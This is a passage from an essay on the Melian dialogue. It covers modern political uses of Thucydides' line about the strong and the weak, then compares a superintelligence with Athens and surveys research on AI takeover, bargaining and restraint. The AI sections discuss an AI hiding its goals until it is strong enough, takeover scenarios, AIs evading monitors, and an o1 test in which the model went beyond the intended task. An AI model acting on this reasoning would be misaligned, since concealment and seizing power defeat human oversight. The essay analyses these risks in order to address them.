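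The Athenian envoys state an extreme kind of realism. They claim that states rule wherever they can by a necessity of nature, which most modern realists would not say. It is harder to tell whether Thucydides was a realist himself. Whether the envoys were right depends on how states have behaved in many times and places, and Thucydides gives only one case, which he partly composed.

### The sentence in current politics

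Modern politicians have used the line from 5.89 as a law, an excuse or a warning, and American presidents alluded to it long before the present arguments about it. In 1918 Woodrow Wilson asked whether all nations should have a common standard of right, "or shall the strong do as they will and the weak suffer without redress?" Morley, in *Thucydides Traps*, recognises this as an echo of the line. Wilson used it as a warning, because he was describing a condition that he wanted international law to end.

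Colin Powell, who became US secretary of state in 2001, preferred a different saying, that of all manifestations of power, restraint impresses men most. He displayed it in his office as a quotation from Thucydides, who never wrote it. The text does contain a similar idea at 5.111, in the envoys' maxim about being moderate towards the weak.

Comparisons with Melos multiplied after 28 February 2025, when President Donald Trump told the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, on television that he did not "have the cards". Trump wanted Ukraine to accept a deal and said otherwise the United States would be "out". He did not mention Thucydides. Morley observes that leaders called Thucydidean rarely mention him, and that their advisers are the ones who read him.

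*The young Athenians*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, compares Trump's advice to the envoys' speech at 5.111 and treats 5.89 as a warning to America. It argues that the belief that power equals justice led Athens directly into civil war. That goes much too far, since the oligarchic coup of 411 followed the disaster in Sicily, and Thucydides never traces either to Melos. The Boston Globe's *The ancient Greeks realized a sad fact about bullies like Trump* adds that American and Russian officials had discussed Ukraine's future in Saudi Arabia with no Ukrainians present. The Melian leaders did better in that respect, because the Athenians at least negotiated with them.

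Logos' *Do the Strong Suffer When They Do What They Want?* identifies the main weakness of the comparison. Athens itself threatened to destroy Melos, whereas the United States was threatening to stop protecting Ukraine from another state. America was closer to Sparta, the distant power whose help the Melians were counting on. The Melians would also have recognised the danger of losing that help, but it differs from the threat Athens made, because a state that withholds help may be breaking a promise or acting meanly without claiming a right to conquer.

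Greenland is a closer match because the stronger state wanted the territory for itself. After ministers had gone to Washington to argue against an American takeover, Schneider (2026) asked in *Might Makes Right Revisited* whether the island was a modern Melos. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, defended the American position by saying that strength, force and power govern the real world. "These are the iron laws of the world since the beginning of time", he said. *Donald Trump's Melian Dialogue*, in History Today, compares his words with those of the Athenians.

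Miller's remark is closer to the envoys' law of nature at 5.105 than to their claim at 5.89. He states a law but uses it as an excuse, because nobody can blame a government for obeying a law of the world. Walzer's question applies to him as well as to the envoys. For generations the United States was strong enough to take Greenland but left it to Denmark, so the iron law evidently had some exceptions.

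Others cite the sentence as a law without trying to gain anything by it. The Cipher Brief's *What Thucydides Tells Us About 2025 Superpower Relations* says that, as Thucydides would have put it, "the law of the strong" governs international relations now more than ever. The "now more than ever" conflicts with the envoys' account, in which the law had always held equally.

The most prominent use of the line so far came on 20 January 2026, when the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the official text on the prime minister's website, the second half of the line reads "the weak must suffer what they must", so the extra "must" was in Carney's script and is not a copying error. Carney's *Davos 2026* (2026), the Forum's transcript of the speech as delivered, also adds a "can", so that the strong "can do what they can". That word may not be his, because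 AI software produced the transcript and editors then tidied it.

Carney calls the line an "aphorism of Thucydides", although Thucydides has the Athenian envoys say it. Carney does not endorse it. He says that people present it as inevitable, and that countries which believe this try to avoid trouble in the hope that "compliance will buy safety". He tells them that it won't, whereas the envoys had promised Melos that submission would keep it safe.

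His speech mainly warns the weak. He says that the strong use trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others, and that middle-sized countries should stop pretending the old rules still protect them. He urges them to make themselves harder to hurt and to act together, because a country that negotiates alone with a much stronger one has to take what it is offered. He also warns the strong, somewhat as the Melians did at 5.98, that allies who feel exploited will look for protection elsewhere.

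Carney thus accepts much of what the Athenian envoys say about how powerful states behave, but rejects their conclusion that the weak should give way. The Melians asked Athens to be fair and hoped that Sparta would come, whereas Carney wants countries like Canada to build enough combined strength to refuse. In the terms of 5.89, they would then be able to exert some compulsion of their own.

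## Would a superintelligence stand where Athens stood at Melos?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, far more capable than humans at practically every task. None exists yet. If one were built and its goals gave no weight to what people want or need, humanity would be at least as badly placed as Melos was in 416 BC, and in some ways worse. Humanity's one clear advantage over the Melians is that people would build the stronger side, so they could decide whether to build it and what goals to give it.

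No prominent writer on AI seems to have explicitly compared a superintelligence to Athens at Melos. Huntsman uses the Melian dialogue only to demonstrate a method of analysing arguments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and *Freeing Thucydides* refer to Thucydides on the danger of war when one power overtakes another. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) comes closer, with a list of conquests that includes the Aztecs, the Incas and Aboriginal Australia. A comparison with Melos therefore has to rely on arguments about unequal power in general.

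### How unequal would the two sides be?

The test at 5.89 is whether each side can constrain the other. Hobbes thought people could, because even the strongest man has to sleep. The American philosopher John Rawls also assumed that people who need rules of justice are roughly equal in power. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that this equality depends on having a human body, since people are vulnerable, die, and cannot be in two places at once. Even an AI with only human-level abilities could run indefinitely and easily make as many copies of itself as the available computers allow.

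At first, though, people would control the AI's computers and electricity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI weaker than humans would have good reason to hide any goals that conflicted with ours until it was strong enough to pursue them. The Athenian envoys told the Melians what Athens wanted, but such an AI might never give people an ultimatum.

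*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments about AI risk assume that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated. The Melians were weak, but they could force Athens into a long siege. Humanity might be in a similar position for a while, before ending up more like Hume's imagined creatures, who could not resist at all.

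### Better or worse placed than Melos?

| Feature | Athens and Melos | A superintelligence and humanity | Humanity's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stronger side wants | Tribute and a show of strength | Probably land, energy and matter | Worse |
| Does it need the weaker side alive? | It preferred taxpayers but could replace them | Perhaps at first | Better at first, then worse |
| Who is watching? | Sparta, neutral cities and restless subjects | Other AIs, or nobody | Unclear |
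| Could its power fail? | Yes, and it did within twelve years | Perhaps never | Worse |
| Do the two sides share an idea of justice? | Yes | The AI would understand ours but might not care | Probably worse |
| Did the weaker side help to make the stronger? | No | Yes | Better |

The Melians could have satisfied Athens by surrendering, and they would have kept their land. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would aim for, but Bengio and colleagues argue that staying in operation and controlling its surroundings would help it achieve almost any goal. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, says the same about energy and matter. He argues that an AI with no concern for living things would burn the biosphere for fuel if that yielded more energy than it took to collect, even though it could also use the Sun. If he is right, people could not satisfy such an AI by submitting, because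 it would have a use for the things they need to live.

Athens had some use for living Melians, though 500 settlers later took their place. An AI might similarly depend on human labour until robots improved. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could meanwhile get its way by paying people, influencing leaders or hacking infrastructure. Soares compares what might follow to the fate of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. He says the remaining horses are there because some people like them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes conditions in which an AI would keep profiting from what humans produce, but the Melians had no such protection once Athens preferred settlers.

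Athens took Melos largely to impress its own subjects. A single superintelligence would lack that motive because it would have nobody to impress, but people would also have no rival power that might rescue them, as the Melians hoped Sparta would. Several AIs might restrain one another, or they might fight. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, considers such a fight the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. A lead of a few days would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so none could slow down for our sake without risking its share. Soares expects one AI to get so far ahead that any such fight would be short.

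The Melians warn Athens that it might one day need mercy itself (5.90), an argument that weakens as a power becomes less likely to fall. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AI could let a single power hold the whole world indefinitely, unlike any empire before it. An AI that was sure of keeping such power could ignore the Melians' warning more safely than Athens did. But it would have to take the warning seriously as long as it had rivals or might still lose to us.

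Sharing a language, gods and customs with the Athenians did not save the Melians, though it may have helped Mytilene. Companies train AI systems on human writing, so a superintelligence would certainly know what people mean by justice. Rawls distinguished being rational, which includes having an idea of what is good, from being reasonable, which includes having a sense of justice. An AI could be rational without being reasonable, and it would then not have the kind of second thoughts that saved Mytilene.

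Humanity's best advantage is its role in making the AI. The Melians had no influence over Athenian power, whereas other islanders had paid for it through their tribute. People today are more like those islanders, and they can still decide what they fund. Bengio and colleagues conclude that we should either not build superintelligent agents or first find a way to make them safe by design. Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people, and the world is not on course to find out.

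This advantage could also become a danger, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks the first one would therefore have a reason to get rid of us, even if we posed no threat to it ourselves. Another commenter on his post replied that even several AI police officers per person would use only a tiny part of an AI society's resources. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than reliably watching them.

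### Is there any room for a bargain?

Bengio and colleagues accept that humans and AIs might make a deal that benefits both, but they point out that such deals generally last because each side gains from the other or could badly hurt it. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that attacking could mean its own destruction. If one found a way to destroy the other with near certainty, it would lose this reason to keep the peace. Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to keep a deal only until it could take over.

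This is close to the Athenian thesis, though Bengio and colleagues offer it as a warning. They find the comparison with predators, which would starve if they ate all their prey, too comforting. They think an invasive species is a better comparison, because companies are designing AI to do what humans do.

A more optimistic view is that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would simply leave the Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, answers this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and is at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of the Sun's light that reaches it is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

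π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. Similarly, being a small prize did not protect Melos. The tribute Athens had demanded from it was only about a fortieth of what the allies together were paying at the start of the war.

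Yudkowsky also doubts that we could trade for the sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the example assumes that Sylvania goes on existing, so it does not show that Freedonia gains more by trading with the Sylvanians than by taking their land.

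Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to keep us safe. To show that a superintelligence would take the sunlight, he must also assume that it would want nearly all the energy it could get and would not care about us at all.

On the first assumption, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to be persistent. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and made it print the answer. The test shows how far a model may go to complete a task, but not that it would seek unlimited energy once the task was done. Yudkowsky also argues that a company that built an easygoing AI would then build a more ambitious one, because it would make more money.

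Christiano questioned the second assumption. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its growth by about a month. With so little for the AI to gain or lose, even a very slight preference for or against our survival would decide whether it killed us. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 per cent than to 99. Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI.

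The Melians' argument from insurance is also stronger if sparing the Earth would use very little of an AI's resources. If it used 4.5 parts in ten billion, and a merciless victor would take everything, restraint would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a defeat by more than 4.5 in ten billion. An AI could be very confident in its power and still be unable to rule out a reduction that large.

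### Is conflict the usual outcome?

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that creatures with different goals mostly cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find more rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out many kinds of jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. A more capable AI would find it easier to kill us, but also easier to avoid us or work with us, so we can't tell from its capability alone which it would do.

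That last point is a good one, but the examples from nature are less reassuring. People ignore most species because those species are not in the way, and have destroyed many others by clearing the forests where they lived. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges this danger. Humans occupy land and use energy on a large scale, so an AI that wanted either would be unlikely to overlook us for long.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts by observing that most conflicts between human groups do not end in war, because fighting destroys things both sides could have shared. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything, and war would cost each side 5 per cent of the total. The AI can then expect 85 per cent from fighting and humanity 5 per cent, so both would do better with any division that gives the AI between 85 and 95 per cent. But if the AI were certain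 to win at a cost of 0.1 per cent, it would have no reason to leave us more than 0.1 per cent.

Goldstein still thinks that war between humans and AIs would be fairly likely. The two sides might disagree about who would win, and a deal would be hard to trust while the AI kept getting stronger. They might also fail to agree on limits to the fighting, since AIs may have no cities or civilians for us to spare in return for their sparing ours. He is discussing AIs about as powerful as humanity, which makes his case more like Athens and Sparta than Athens and Melos. He says that for dramatically stronger AIs, such models of conflict are no more useful than they are for people stepping on ant-hills.

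### Agreements made before anyone is strong

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China, for example, could promise now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, and controlling everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

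When the Delian League began in 478 BC, its members did not know that Athens would come to rule them, and they could have asked for a right to leave or insisted on keeping their own ships. Melos stayed out of the League and appealed to a principle that would protect everyone only later, when Athens already knew it was the stronger side.

Humans and AIs could not easily make the same kind of agreement with each other, because both might already expect the AIs to become stronger. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's idea of giving AIs legal rights, such as the right to own themselves and make contracts. These rights could give AIs a reason to support a legal system that also protects us. But the objection that Bengio and colleagues make to any such deal applies here too, since an AI that no longer needed the courts could ignore them.

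Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing not to build superintelligent agents until somebody can make them safe, because governments can still constrain one another. They would have to agree before any of them had such a system, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises believable would be very hard, though they think AI itself might help.

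## Would a superintelligence have any reason for restraint?

The Athenian envoys told the Melians that Athens would profit by not destroying them (5.93). Living subjects could pay tribute every year. Diodotus had argued for sparing Mytilene on similar grounds. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson applies this reasoning to AI. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and seeks as many resources as it can get, and asks when it would still gain by leaving people something.

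His example is an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Unlike the houses in the jungle model, zinc has to be produced, so an AI that takes everything now may have less to take later.

### When does it pay to leave people something?

Suppose governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would gain most by stealing the zinc if nobody reacted, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and face the penalty. Punishing the AI also hurts people, and they will do it only if the theft hurts them more. An AI that knows this can get away with small thefts.

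A stronger AI could ignore any punishment, but it might have rivals. If people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, an AI that robs them gets a large haul once and little afterwards. Suppose it can take 10 this year and 2 in every later year, or hold back and take 6 every year. Let *d* be the value it puts on a gain next year, as a fraction of the same gain now. Holding back is at least as good if *d* × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6, or *d* ≥ 0.5. Thompson calls this competition a "market for theft". The Melians could not use such competition because they could not move their fields to another empire.

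With only one dominant AI, people have nowhere else to go. The same calculation can still favour restraint, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson had made this argument about dictators. A patient AI would therefore tax people instead of robbing them, and Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs only short-term goals to make them safer could backfire, since it would weaken this reason for restraint. An AI might also fix its tax in advance to encourage people to produce more, which the envoys never offered to do with the tribute.

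Such restraint could still leave people miserable. The tax is still theft, even though it doesn't take everything, and Thompson applies the same logic to slavery. A patient owner would feed and educate its human slaves and give them medical care if that made them more productive.

Thompson's last case is an AI with no long-term stake in people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc and each gets one chance to take it. People could then produce only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc is worth 8 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 5, it will pay if it is patient enough to value later delivery at least five-eighths as much as immediate delivery.

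Thompson says that people do worse in each case than in the one before, but in his own payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as people whose government can punish the AI, and better than people who pay the tax. This result depends on two limits the model places on the AI. The AI can't take its payment back, because the game ends when people deliver the zinc. It also can't force anyone to work, although conquerors often have.

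Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. The Melians could neither punish Athens nor leave, but Athens did not have to be short-sighted to destroy them, because it had 500 settlers to put in their place. A patient conqueror has reason to spare its subjects only until somebody else can pay more. Patience may even make things worse for people, since an AI that plans far ahead has more reason to spend resources now on machines that will replace human workers later.

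Thompson answers that an AI could be better than people at producing zinc and still leave the job to them, because it had more valuable uses for its computers. He also briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### What if the AI no longer needs people?

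*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the AI's need for people as something that can change. This is in effect a reply to Thompson's paper, though Mohseni does not discuss it. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni counts a deal between humans and AI as mutualism only if it leaves people better off than they were before AI.

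In his model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and people get a share *x*. The AI's *independence*, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. It can produce nothing without people if *θ* is 0, and does not need them if *θ* is 1. The two important values of *x* are the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going, and the share that restores the welfare people had before AI.

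Suppose the AI does not care about people. If it takes everything, it produces *θ* of its maximum output. If it gives people enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − *x*. It gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, while people gain only if *x* is more than the share that restores their former welfare. A deal that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

*θ* < 1 − (the larger of the two shares).

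This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because capability multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without people.

Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and people hold everything, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources.

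| Productivity of resources in human hands (before AI = 1) | Share that restores former welfare | Independence must stay below | Cost of conflict a fully independent AI must face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | more than 0.33 of its output |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | more than 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | more than 0.01 |

The table assumes that people can keep working on a smaller share than the one that restores their welfare.

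Staying below the limit makes a deal that benefits both sides possible but does not guarantee it. With productivity at 10 and independence at 0.6, any human share between 0.1 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off. But suppose people can keep working if they receive a share of only 0.05, and would do even worse in a conflict. An AI with all the bargaining power would then give them 0.05, and their welfare would be 0.39 instead of 0.63.

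Athens offered Melos a deal that was better than destruction but worse than independence. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point (what it would get without a deal), which may be far below what it had before the two sides met.

Once the AI is fully independent, only the cost of a conflict can make it leave people as well off as before. With productivity at 10, that cost has to be more than a tenth of what the AI could produce with all the resources. If people could destroy 50 units of output, they would be safe from an AI that could produce 100, because it would lose half, but not from one that could produce 1,000, because it would lose only a twentieth. People therefore do not need the equal compulsion described in 5.89, but they need more compulsion as the AI's potential output grows.

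Competition between AIs does not remove the limit, because rivals will bid for human help but never offer more than it is worth to them. At an independence of 0.95, they would offer at most 0.05, half of what people need in this example. People also compete with each other. If the AI can get the same help from several groups, the groups will undercut each other until each gets only what it would have got without a deal.

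In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for them, they stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. Everyone else already depends heavily on the AI's care when its independence is 0.5, partly because they are assumed to have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

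### Could legal rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that changing the law could make restraint more attractive to an AI. At present, a company owns its AI and may delete it whenever it likes. An AI with its own goals would therefore expect its owners to shut it down, and threatening it with further punishment would add no deterrence.

In one model, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. If they leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won.

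Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which companies already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that a court can enforce. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

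This sum treats a distant gain as equal to an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would generally just require more deals. But discounting also limits how much an endless series of deals can be worth, so the plan, like Thompson's tax, needs a patient AI. If an AI made one deal a day and valued a gain a year away at less than about 80 per cent of the same gain today, the value of its deals would never add up to 5,000, and it would still do better by attacking.

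The deals also have to remain worth making, and Salib and Goldstein use an example to show how they might. A lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people for work it could do better itself, and save its chips for something more valuable.

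They admit an important exception. If the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, keeping them alive uses up more than their work is worth, and the AI does better to take the energy and let them starve. Rights would also make no difference to an AI so powerful that it could win a war with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They write of such systems, "We are dead either way."

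Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, and they suggest ways to delay it. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. People could also build a system that would wreck advanced chip production if an AI attacked, much as Nietzsche's besieged town could burn itself. Both ideas keep up the losses from conflict or the value of trade, the two kinds of leverage in Mohseni's model.

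### Where do they disagree?

Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as success. Thompson is content if the AI does not take everything, and Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent a catastrophic war. Mohseni asks whether people end up better off than before AI. An AI that peacefully gave people half of what they needed to be as well off as before would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

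The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI will keep needing what people make. Thompson assumes it will. Salib and Goldstein think the need could last much longer than most people expect. Mohseni assumes it will shrink as AI becomes more capable, though he accepts that it might not if new tasks for people keep appearing. None of them proves their view, but each reaches a sensible conclusion if that view is right.

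Neither the example of the lawyer and the accountant nor Yudkowsky's example of Freedonia and Sylvania shows that trading is more profitable than taking. If a worker saves the AI computing worth 3 but uses land and energy worth 5, the AI gains by getting rid of the worker.

Whether trade would give a powerful AI a reason for restraint depends largely on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI short of energy might build fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips instead and have a use for people again. But making and running chips takes energy and materials, so an AI that kept building them would probably run short eventually of things that people need too. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that people could keep well-paid jobs alongside superhuman AI, makes an exception for this case. Trade is a good reason for restraint while AIs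 depend on factories and power stations that people run, but it looks much weaker after that.

### An AI that cares about people

The reasons for restraint discussed so far all depend on people being able to help or hurt the AI. It might also hold back because it cared about them. Many Athenians thought the decree against Mytilene was monstrous before Diodotus argued that reversing it was in their interest. Mohseni reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that an AI will replace us unless it cares for us as a mother cares for her baby.

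Mohseni measures an AI's care, or alignment, with a number *a* between 0 and 1. The AI gives weight *a* to human welfare and 1 − *a* to its own output. Thompson's AI has an *a* of 0, and an AI with an *a* of 1 values only human welfare.

Suppose an AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from a conflict, and productivity in human hands is 10. If the AI's capability, meaning its output from all the resources, is 100, giving people the tenth they need reduces the AI's output by 10 units and gives them welfare of 0.63. If the AI puts weight *a* on human welfare and 1 − *a* on its own output, it prefers this to giving them nothing only when *a* × 0.63 is more than (1 − *a*) × 10, so *a* must be above 0.94. An AI with all the bargaining power would need a slightly higher *a* to give them a tenth, because it will choose the share it likes best.

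| Capability of the AI | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The trend matters more than the exact figures, which mean little because they depend on the units chosen for output and welfare. As capability grows, the care required for safety approaches 1, so an AI that cared about people a fair amount could be safe at one level of capability and dangerous at a higher one.

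Mohseni gets this trend by assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable, so extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. If the AI's goals can be satisfied, the requirement levels off. It also levels off if people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, and the figures then stay at 0.61 and 0.73. If people needed only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the minimum at a capability of 1,000 would be less than one in a million, although an AI that could use the whole Sun would probably have a capability far above 1,000.

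The AI also has to care about the right thing. Training may teach it to care about something measurable, such as how satisfied people say they are, that only partly tracks how well they are doing. If half of its concern is for people's real welfare and half is for something its choices do not affect, a nominal care of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.82.

If there are many AIs, those that care about people also have to survive competition with those that don't. Suppose that caring AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources, uncaring ones keep everything, and each kind multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30 per cent of their resources, uncaring AIs lose 15 per cent on average. That is more than caring AIs leave to people, so the uncaring ones die out. If the monitors catch only a fifth, uncaring AIs lose 6 per cent on average and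 spread.

The monitors may be AIs too, and only the AIs that care will do the monitoring. Even if they catch half of the uncaring AIs when those are rare, they will catch a smaller share as uncaring AIs replace them. Once more than a third of the AIs have stopped caring, the expected penalty is too small to keep them from replacing the rest.
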